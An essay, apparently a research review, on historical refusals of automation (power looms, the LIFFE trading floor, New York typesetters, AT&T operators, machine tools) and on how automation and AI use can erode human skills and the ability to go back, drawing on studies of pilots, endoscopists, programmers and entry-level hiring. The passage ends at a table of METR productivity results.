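The power loom had only a small cost advantage at first. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. The slower loom could compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, employed women at lower pay, and soon had a machine that prepared the thread and let one weaver mind two looms. Allen calculates that a standard piece of hand-woven cloth cost 300 pence at the high wages of the time, and that a power loom could match that cost at 33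 passes a minute. If weavers had still been earning 70% of a labourer's wage, the hand-woven piece would have cost 245 pence and the power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed it didn't reach until around 1820. By 1860 it averaged 200, and hand weavers couldn't have matched its costs at any wage they could live on.

Allen concludes that the power loom might never have been invented if the weavers had not earned so much. His best evidence is the linen industry in Ulster, where wages were much lower. Weavers there still worked by hand in the 1840s, although the cotton power loom needed only minor changes to weave linen. After famine and emigration reduced the workforce, wages rose and manufacturers began installing power looms. This shows that Ulster's hand looms lasted because the weavers were poor, and it is good evidence that wages affect when firms adopt a machine. It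 is weaker evidence about invention, because Ulster's manufacturers could buy a loom that English inventors had already perfected.

The cotton weavers asked Parliament for help. In 1808 the House of Commons turned down a bill for a minimum wage, and in 1835 it rejected another that would have set up boards to fix weavers' pay. Power looms wove almost no cloth in 1808, so the first petitioners were suffering mainly because war had disrupted trade and there were too many weavers. By 1835 power looms wove 71% of the cloth. A minimum wage for hand weaving alone would then have made hand-woven cloth more expensive and probably sped up the switch to power looms. To protect hand weaving, Parliament would have had to tax or limit the power looms.

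People with capital decided whether to automate weaving, so saying that the weavers refused to automate is a little misleading. The smallest efficient mill had 100 looms and cost about £4,500 to build and equip, which hardly any weaver could afford. Weavers could refuse to work in a mill, and many did.

### The London futures exchange

The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) could have automated its trading but for years chose not to. It opened in 1982 and was owned by its members, who traded by open outcry, calling out bids and offers on a trading floor. In 1988 it launched a future on the Bund, the German government's long-term bond. A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, and banks used this one to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. The Bund future soon became LIFFE's busiest contract.

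German banks wanted that business in Germany. Seventeen of them founded the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt in January 1990, with electronic trading from the start. In November it launched a Bund future essentially identical to the one LIFFE traded on its floor, and offered it to the same sort of customer. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) reconstructs the contest, which ended with the whole market in Frankfurt.

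| Date | DTB's share of trading in Bund futures |
|---|---|
| November 1990 | Very small |
| Mid-July 1991 | Almost 20% |
| 1992 to 1996 | About 30% |
| September 1997 | Below half |
| End of 1997 | About half |
| Mid-July 1998 | LIFFE had clearly lost the market |
| 1999 | Effectively all |

LIFFE's great advantage was liquidity, meaning traders could buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. Liquidity comes from having many traders in one place, so each trader has a reason to go where the others already are. DTB overcame this advantage at first only because leading German banks agreed in 1991 to stand ready to buy and sell there, and later committed to specific volumes. Their support brought DTB's market share to about 30%, where it stayed for five years. In 1996, an observer could have cited those five years as proof that LIFFE's trading floor was safe.

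DTB's advantage on each trade was modest. Over the whole contest, its average fee was 0.52 Deutschmarks a contract, against 0.94 at LIFFE, for a contract covering 250,000 Deutschmarks of bonds. Electronic trading also saved on brokers, since a floor trade needed one on the floor as well as the one talking to the client. But DTB required larger deposits and paid no interest on them. A study that Cantillon and Yin cite found that the two markets were about equally liquid around 1995, though the typical trade at LIFFE was more than twice as large. It also found that business tended to move to London when prices were volatile. The floor may well have been the better market for some traders.

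The decisive difference was where firms could trade from. To trade directly at LIFFE, a firm needed staff in London. DTB could in principle put a screen anywhere, but national regulators prevented this, and at first only firms with an office in Germany could join. A European Union directive that came into force in January 1996 let firms authorised in one member state trade on exchanges in all the others. A month later American regulators allowed traders in the United States to use DTB. During 1996 DTB installed access points in Amsterdam, Chicago and Zurich. The rule changes did little for LIFFE's trading floor, because firms still had to send people there.

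Most of DTB's new members had never belonged to LIFFE. Cantillon and Yin estimate that joining an exchange involved hidden costs three to four times as large as the admission fee, and that the new rules greatly reduced them. Firms that had paid brokers to trade for them could now afford to join DTB and trade for themselves. DTB's membership rose from a low of 62 establishments to a high of 309. LIFFE's membership stayed between 141 and 156 even as it lost the market, so watching for departing members would have given it almost no warning.

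LIFFE went from market leader to loser in about ten months. In August 1997 DTB extended its hours to match LIFFE's, and in September both exchanges stopped charging transaction fees on the Bund. LIFFE was still ahead that month, but DTB took the lead in the last quarter and had won by mid-July 1998. LIFFE overhauled its fees in March 1998, but by then DTB was offering LIFFE's members free computers and software, and advertising in the major newspapers that LIFFE could have its trading system for free.

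LIFFE moved its own Bund trading onto screens in August 1998, after the traders had gone. It launched a new contract to compete with the Bund, but the new contract failed. In February 1999 it gave up member ownership and became an all-electronic exchange. Cantillon and Yin tracked trading firms, not individual floor traders, so their work doesn't show what floor traders earned afterwards. However, electronic trading made floor brokers unnecessary, and the traders can't have kept their bargaining position once the floor closed.

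LIFFE's refusal to automate passed three of the four tests for a real option. Nobody ordered the exchange to automate, it could afford to keep the floor for years, and it had both floor-trading skills and an electronic system, which it had used for after-hours trading since 1989. The refusal failed the fourth test, staying power, because it couldn't last once an electronic rival could reach traders everywhere. National regulations had protected the floor for most of the 1990s, although nobody had written them for that purpose.

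Other factors also contributed. One person in the industry told Cantillon and Yin that German banks "had a gun on their heads" to use DTB. Such political pressure could explain the first 30%, but it doesn't easily explain a later surge of new members from outside Germany. Trading in Bund futures also grew fifteenfold in the 1990s, which made a young market liquid sooner than it otherwise would have been. Cantillon and Yin call their results preliminary, and their estimates of how much liquidity mattered depend on the model they use.

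### The New York typesetters

New York's newspaper typesetters held off automation for longer than most of their trade, and were paid for eventually accepting it. They belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union ("Big Six") and cast lines of type in hot metal on Linotype machines. After the Second World War, publishers in other cities brought in new equipment to get around the union, but in New York Big Six kept "a virtual veto over automation" (Freeman, 2021, *A Useful and Remunerative Job*).

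Computers were starting to set type by the early 1960s, and Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) describes non-union papers such as the Los Angeles Times rushing to install them. But the Los Angeles Times wasn't competing for readers in New York, where all seven major dailies dealt with the same union, Big Six. If one of them couldn't automate, neither could the others, so none could use cheaper typesetting to undercut the rest. In effect, the union imposed a joint refusal on the city's publishers.

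In December 1962 Big Six struck four of the seven papers, and the other three locked their workers out. The city went without its main newspapers for 114 days. The printers won a rise of $12.63 a week, up from the publishers' offer of $9.20. The publishers gained the right to set some type from punched tape produced elsewhere, but Freeman notes that the contract strictly limited its use, banned layoffs because of it and gave the union a share of the savings. The union's claim to a share could amount to a veto. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that when the New York Post wanted to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half the savings in wages, and the paper gave up the machine.

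By 1967 four of the seven papers had gone, including three that had merged into one paper that soon closed. Vanity Fair holds that the strike helped to kill them, and the Herald Tribune returned from it with 92,000 fewer daily readers and a payroll more than $1.2 million higher. But several of the papers were already fragile, and television was taking their advertising. The strike probably did more harm than the lack of computers, because readers lost the habit of buying a paper. The closures are therefore poor evidence of how much the papers lost by going without the new machines.

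Meanwhile, the machines improved. American newspapers had installed nearly 120 typesetting computers by 1965, according to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*. During a 1974 dispute, managers at the Daily News published the paper without its printers. Typesetters could no longer stop the presses by striking, so they had lost the threat that their veto over automation depended on.

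The union gave up its veto over automation while it could still get concessions in return. In an eleven-year contract with the Times and the Daily News, about 1,800 printers received jobs for life, six months of paid leave and a $2,500 bonus if they agreed to retire. The papers gained an unlimited right to automate and to let the workforce shrink as people left. Members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The Times set its last hot-metal type in July 1978.

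The typesetters kept their jobs while their numbers fell, and the people who lost most were those who would have entered the trade later. The typesetters also lost their bargaining power. Composing rooms emptied within a few years, the national union survived only by merging with the telephone workers' union, and managers could now print a paper during a strike. Two decades later, the Daily News and the Post used that ability in fierce campaigns against their remaining unions.

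### AT&T and its operators

If competition forces firms to automate, a firm with few competitors should be able to automate slowly. AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators, and it was a regulated monopoly for most of that time. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch for connecting calls in 1889, but AT&T didn't open its first dial exchange until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978.

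Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, doubt that monopoly explains why AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching. Regulators limited AT&T's return on capital, so it had some reason to buy machines and use the investment to justify higher rates. It also had the money and made its own equipment. Managers knew that manual switching had a serious problem, because the number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 telephones has about a billion possible pairs. AT&T worried that it would eventually need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

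Their explanation is that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls for billing, helped people who were lost and handled emergencies, and AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and numbers around them. Changing one task meant changing nearly everything else. Feigenbaum and Gross express this in a model in which every activity combines its own task with one shared task, such as switching. Automating either task saves *α*/2 per activity, and there is a further benefit *β* when both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. The basic cost of an activity is then:

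- 1 − *β* if both tasks are manual
- 1 − *α*/2 if only the shared task is automatic
- 1 − *α* − *β* if both are automatic

With made-up values of *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, these come to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50. Automating the switch alone makes the firm worse off, although automating everything would save a lot. The firm has to pay for all the changes together, and in a small town the savings may never cover the cost. The machine can therefore go unused for decades even if nobody at the firm objects to it.

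AT&T therefore automated where it gained most. Dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, mainly in larger places, which shows that a monopolist may automate quickly for its own reasons. But Feigenbaum and Gross don't show that a rival would have made no difference. Some small independent companies had adopted Strowger's switch early for rural exchanges because they struggled to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T could leave small towns with operators until the 1970s partly because customers there had no other telephone company to join.

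The operators had little say in the switch to dial, which cut their number by nearly half in smaller cities. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, traced individual women through the census and found that former operators were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying work or out of work. The next generation of young women found jobs at the same overall rate as before, because clerical and service work grew. By contrast, the typesetters' deal protected the people already in the trade and closed it to newcomers.

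### The machine tools that the Air Force wanted

After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to make a lathe or milling machine run by itself. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements so it could repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements as numbers. General Electric built a working record-playback system in the 1940s, but industry settled on numerical control.

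The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that cost does not explain the choice of numerical control. The US Air Force wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft, so it paid for much of the technology's development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors' factories. A contractor that could pass its costs on to the government had little reason to fear a cheaper rival. Managers also liked numerical control because it moved decisions about how to cut metal from the machinist to the office.

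Most small metalworking shops went without numerical control into the 1970s because the machines were expensive and needed programmers. Few of their direct rivals had it either, so they were under little pressure to adopt it. Managers at firms that did adopt it didn't get all the control they had hoped for. The early machines often went wrong, so firms still needed experienced machinists beside them, and those machinists could bargain over pay. General Electric tried giving machinists at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, more say over their work, but ended the experiment in the 1970s. Noble believes managers ended it to protect their authority.

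Noble probably makes record-playback look better than it was. It could copy only what a machinist could already cut by hand, and some aircraft parts had curves too difficult to cut that way. Once small computers became cheap, numerical control spread to ordinary workshops because it saved them money. His evidence is strongest for the first two decades, when managers who said that progress left them no alternative were often choosing what the Air Force would pay for or what they themselves preferred.

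### Comparing the five

| Case | Rivalry | Competitive edge | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers | Strong | Tiny in 1803, overwhelming by the 1840s | From 10% to 95% of cloth in 25 years |
| LIFFE | Very strong | Modest on each trade, large in reach | About ten months from leading to losing |
| Typesetters | Weak on typesetting costs | Large by 1974 | Four years from agreement to full conversion at the Times |
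| AT&T | Weak for most of the period | Large in cities, small in little towns | 59 years from first dial exchange to last |
| Machine tools | Weak among military contractors | Doubtful at first | Decades |

Collapse was fastest where rivalry was strongest, and adoption was slowest where rivalry was weak, as one would expect if competition matters. The typesetters are an exception, because the Times converted in four years under little pressure from other papers. This is probably because the machines had kept improving while the union blocked them, so the paper could install a mature system as soon as the union agreed. Refusing for longer can therefore make the eventual change more abrupt.

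The size of the advantage from automating is by itself a poor predictor of how quickly those who refused lost out. DTB's advantage on a single trade was small, but traders gather where other traders are, so it was enough to move the whole market. The power loom needed a much larger advantage to eliminate hand weaving, because one customer's choice of cloth hardly affected the next customer's. The five cases are too few and too different to show how much of the speed was due to rivalry and how much to the technology.

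The cases are also a biased sample, because historians are more likely to write about a refusal that ends in a strike or a collapse than one that succeeds quietly. In a little-remembered case from 1961, New York's Transit Authority planned to test a subway shuttle train with no crew, and the transport workers' union threatened to stop the whole system. The Authority agreed to keep a driver on board during the trial, then found the savings disappointing and eventually dropped the idea, as Freeman recounts. The union didn't have to defend its refusal for long because the automated train offered little advantage.

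Some failures also go unrecorded. A small firm that kept its old methods and closed ten years later may have left no archive, and its owner may have attributed the closure to something else, such as rent. This makes it hard to tell which way the bias runs overall. A fair test would follow every occasion when someone offered a workable machine, including those where nothing happened. It would also include societies that have turned down profitable technologies for much longer than in the five cases here. These cases can show how refusal fails, but not how often.

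### Whose choice was it?

In most of these cases, workers lost the choice because someone else decided to automate. Mill owners built the power looms, and Parliament could have protected the weavers but considered it and declined. Most weavers had no vote, so this was not a decision by society as a whole. Buyers of cloth gained from lower prices. The typesetters' union and the newspapers bargained over automation directly, and AT&T's managers decided when each town would lose its operators.

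A worker's loss of bargaining power is weak evidence that society has lost control of a technology, because control may simply lie with employers or officials who want the machine. This is serious for the worker, and it can become serious for everyone if objectors can no longer make anyone listen. But a government that could have protected hand weaving and chose not to still had control, unlike one that couldn't protect it.

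LIFFE comes closest to a change that nobody chose. No official decided to end floor trading in Bund futures. European governments were opening their markets to one another, and each trading firm wanted cheap access to a busy exchange. A firm that preferred the floor would have found fewer people to trade with there each month. Yet regulators could still set rules for the electronic exchange that replaced the floor, and they could have closed it.

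## Does automation destroy the skills needed to go back?

If European regulators had shut Frankfurt's electronic exchange in 1999, London's floor traders could probably have gone back to shouting bids within weeks. Regulators could still have ordered the shutdown in 2020, but by then most of those traders would have retired, and hardly anyone younger would have known the work.

The ability to work without automation disappears in several ways. People get worse at tasks they stop doing, and newcomers who start after a task is automated may never learn it. An organisation can also scrap its old equipment, lose its records, or lose the few employees who knew why a process worked. A rusty worker may need only some practice, but a newcomer may need years of training, and recovering a forgotten process may take a research programme.

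### Braverman and the factory records

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers deskill workers in order to control them. A craftsman both plans a job and carries it out. Managers move the planning into an office and give workers simple, repetitive tasks. The workers are then cheaper and easier to replace, and they no longer know enough to run the work themselves.

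A survey that the US Congress ordered in the 1890s allows a test of Braverman's claim. Agents of the Commissioner of Labor recorded every step in making hundreds of products, such as 100 pairs of men's lace shoes, first in a modern factory and then by the old hand method. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) matched 4,398 steps across 550 products and used job titles to classify the workers by skill. Skilled workers did 44% of the work under the hand method and 13% in the factories.

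Braverman was therefore right that factory jobs took less skill, but powered machinery explains only part of the change. The skilled share also fell, from 43% to 18%, in the nearly half of factory steps that used no powered machinery. To isolate the effect of machinery, Atack and colleagues used the fact that engineers of the time could mechanise some actions, such as cutting and sewing, but not others, such as overseeing. They estimate that machinery accounts for about 16% of the deskilling and the division of labour for about 45%, although they don't claim to have shown that the division of labour was the cause. A worker in a hand workshop did about half of the steps in making a product, while a factory worker did 9%.

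An organisation that delegates some tasks to AI could lose skills in the same way, by reorganising everyone's work around the system. For example, a hospital might have one person check the AI's scan readings and another explain them to patients. After some years, it might employ nobody who could do a radiologist's whole job.

The survey probably exaggerates deskilling in manufacturing as a whole, because the agents looked for the most advanced factories and the most primitive hand methods. Job titles also describe only a worker's current work, which may not use all of their skills. A shoemaker who took a job minding a machine could still make a shoe, at least for a while.

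Katz and Margo's *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* finds that manufacturing "hollowed out" in the nineteenth century, as more skilled office staff and less skilled machine operatives and labourers replaced artisans. Across the whole economy, however, the share of low-skill jobs fell and the share of high-skill jobs rose between 1850 and the early twentieth century. This counts against the claim that workers in general became less skilled, which is one reading of Braverman. But the growth in high-skill jobs did not preserve the skills needed to go back, since a bookkeeper doesn't know how to make shoes.

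For about a quarter of the products, the government's agents could visit rural workshops that still used the hand method. For most of the others, they "had to hunt for employers or workmen" who had once done the work, and in one case the information dated from 1813. The agents needed only a description of the work, but a manufacturer who wanted to restart hand production would also have needed the workers and their tools.

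### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can also weaken the skills of people whose job is to take over when the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, explains that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes emergencies. But an operator who spends most shifts watching a screen gets little practice at controlling the process.

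Bainbridge argues that operators can lose both their physical skill and their knowledge of the process when automation takes over. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching the automated system, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Their knowledge of the process also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing for the past half hour, and someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that information. Emergencies require more skill than ordinary running, but the operator has to handle them while out of practice.

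Bainbridge also reports a worry that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, an automated system may look safest in its first decade, while its supervisors still remember how to do the work manually. If a hospital introduced AI last year and its radiologists had trained on thousands of unaided scans, its good results are weak evidence of how it would cope with an AI failure in 2045.

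She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or else training them on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least real practice. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control. She mentions this as a sign of how much skill matters to workers, but those operators were presumably well practiced.

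### Pilots and doctors

Bainbridge made an argument and reported no experiment of her own. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, in routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

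The experiment suggests that Bainbridge was right to worry about knowledge and perhaps too pessimistic about physical skill. But Casner's team had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had declined. All 16 had also learned to fly before they relied on the automation, so the experiment can't show how pilots without that experience would manage.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor had AI help. The study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the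 three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With the margin of error, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on AI and were less motivated and focused without it. A lapse of attention is as bad as a lost skill for a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it should be easier to reverse.

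AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, thought the heavier workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Even with AI help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had AI. That difference could be due to chance, but if the only change had been that doctors got worse at working alone, we would expect the AI-assisted rate to be at least as high as the old one.

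*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. Researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

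Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their Norwegian trial had stopped altogether. Any deskilling in Poland might therefore have worn off if those doctors had stopped too. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

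*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is therefore limited, and it covers months rather than decades.

### People who learn with AI

Beginners could be more vulnerable than experienced workers because they have no earlier skill to return to. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, an add-on that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

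The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

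Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more motivated to learn. Still, the fastest approach was among the worst for learning, and a junior programmer with a deadline has good reason to choose it.

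The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which need less input from the user. In one of their pilot studies, about a third of the people they told to work without AI used it anyway.

Most studies have not found such a large effect. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 studies of programming. AI made programmers moderately more productive but had no significant effect on students' exam results. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, whereas Shen and Tamkin found a loss of 0.74. This may be because students know they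 will have to pass an exam, while paid participants told to work quickly have less reason to learn.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

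None of this shows how years of daily AI use will affect people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to measure. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of workers, but they show only what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

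Working programmers report less practice at writing code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. Of all participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and in general they had moved towards directing and checking what AI wrote. An engineer who learned to program ten years ago can draw on that experience when checking, but someone who starts in 2026 may have to acquire it some other way.

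### Fewer beginners

A trade can also lose its skills because firms stop hiring people to learn them. The most detailed evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University based on records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. The figure in the August version was 13%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, with little sign of losses where people use it as an aid.

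Interest rates rose over the same period, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The Stanford group found similar results when they left technology firms out, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, also reports a sharp contraction among coding bootcamps, which offer short courses for new programmers. One of them, Momentum Learning, closed in April 2024, and its co-founder blamed AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Founders of failed businesses may prefer to blame technology, so this is weak evidence on its own.

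A single firm can stop hiring beginners and still find experienced staff, because other firms have trained them. If every firm stops hiring beginners, the supply of experienced staff eventually runs out. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that trains beginners pays for their mistakes and may then lose them to a rival that trains nobody. As a result, every firm could want experienced staff in 2040 and still find it unprofitable to train them.

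Such a shortage develops slowly. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a country has 100 people who can read chest scans without AI, 5% of those remaining leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. About 60 remain after ten years and 36 after twenty. Now suppose the country changes its mind. Each remaining reader can teach one newcomer at a time, training takes five years, and newcomers start teaching once they qualify. Readers still leave at 5% a year, but trainees stay until they qualify.

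| Years without training | Readers left | Time needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 5 years |
| 20 | 36 | 10 years |
| 30 | 21 | 15 years |
| 40 | 13 | 20 years |

The change in any one year is small, and for the first decade most hospitals could still find a reader if they needed one. But the time needed to recover keeps growing, and once the last reader has gone, nobody can train new ones. The example optimistically assumes that the remaining readers stay good at a job they may not have done for decades, though it also makes the pessimistic assumptions that a teacher can take only one trainee and that retired readers never help.

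### Organisations that went back

On 19 March 2019, ransomware disabled computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Hydro refused to pay the ransom. Many of its plants switched to manual operation, with staff working from printed orders, and some retired workers returned to help. About a week later, the hardest-hit division, which shapes aluminium into parts, was running at 70% to 80% of normal output, apart from one unit that had almost stopped. The attack still cost Hydro more than 500 million kroner in the first half of the year.

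Hydro could recover quickly because it still had its furnaces and presses, and people who knew how to run them without the usual software. It also had to do without that software for only weeks. If the attack had come twenty years later, the retired workers who helped might no longer have been available.

By 2006 the US Naval Academy had dropped celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. Restoring it was fairly easy because the centuries-old method was fully written down, the tables it needs were still in print, and students at the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped learning it, since their licensing examination required it. However, the new lessons took only a few hours,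 which is enough to explain the method but probably not enough to make anyone good at using it at sea.

The American nuclear weapons programme had a much harder time remaking Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Officials had to build a new facility. The problems with Fogbank cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

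Even after engineers had reconstructed the process from the records, the new material did not come out right. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually traced the problem to an ingredient from a supplier. The original ingredient had contained an impurity that the material needed, and modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered either, so better records of what they knew would not have been enough.

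Fogbank shows how an organisation can lose knowledge when production stops. No machine took over the work, so this is not a case of automation, but the same loss could happen wherever delegation to AI leaves an older process unused.

### Can AI teach the skills back?

Hydro, the Navy and the nuclear programme all managed to go back, but their cases were easier in one respect, because none of them had to keep up with a rival still using the better technology. They also had strong reasons to spend what it took. A town that wanted its telephone operators back would find it hard to justify the money, and nobody will probably ever need most lost skills again. The worry is about work that people might urgently want to take back because a system has failed or they no longer trust it.

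AI might make going back easier by teaching people the skills they need. In the scan-reading example, halving the training time from five years to two and a half would cut the recovery time after twenty years of automation from ten years to five. If AI instead let each reader teach two newcomers at once, the country would be back to 99 readers after five years.

Some evidence suggests that the tutor's design matters. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised without AI. This suggests that careful design can prevent the harm, but it gives no reason to expect faster training.

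Some skills also depend on experience that explanation can't replace. A study that Pedersen and colleagues cite estimated that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to become adequate at finding adenomas. A tutor might reduce those numbers, but trainees would still need to examine patients, who may object if the AI does it better. AI can't teach what nobody recorded, such as the importance of Fogbank's impurity. And if people want the skill back because they distrust AI, they may not want AI to teach it.

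Keeping people in practice, as Bainbridge recommended, would be safer, but it gets more expensive as the machine improves. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan alone and one minute with AI. If she reads one scan in ten alone to stay in practice, her average time per scan rises from 1 minute to 1.9, so the hospital needs nearly twice as many hours of her work. If AI cuts the assisted time to six seconds, the same amount of practice makes her average about eleven times as long as it would be if she used AI for every scan. Unless a rule required all hospitals to keep up this practice, those that did would have higher costs than rivals that didn't.

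## How optional is AI today?

A person who uses AI at work may be keeping up with rivals, obeying an employer, using software that came with AI built in, or enjoying the help. Only the first is competitive pressure in the strict sense. The reason for using AI affects how refusal could be made easier. An agreement among rivals to limit AI use would help a firm that fears being undercut, but not a school whose search engine has AI built in.

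Competition can still cause the other pressures. An employer may order staff to use AI because a rival's staff use it, and a supplier may add AI to a product because it fears losing customers to another supplier. The worker, or the school that uses the product, then faces pressure that began as competition between employers or suppliers.

Most firms apparently still did not use AI in 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used it that year, up from 13.5% in 2024. More than half of large firms used it, compared with only about one in six small firms. The US Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025. These figures are roughly a year old and include firms that use AI for anything at all, so they are a poor guide to how much work firms delegate to it.

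If four in five firms could stay in business without AI, refusing it wasn't yet ruinous in most industries. It may become ruinous, as weaving by hand did in Britain after 1820.

### Programmers who don't want to go without

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found some of the best evidence on users' own preference while studying how AI affects programmers' speed. In its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. All of them worked on their own open-source projects, and their median experience was ten years. They described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

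| Group | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
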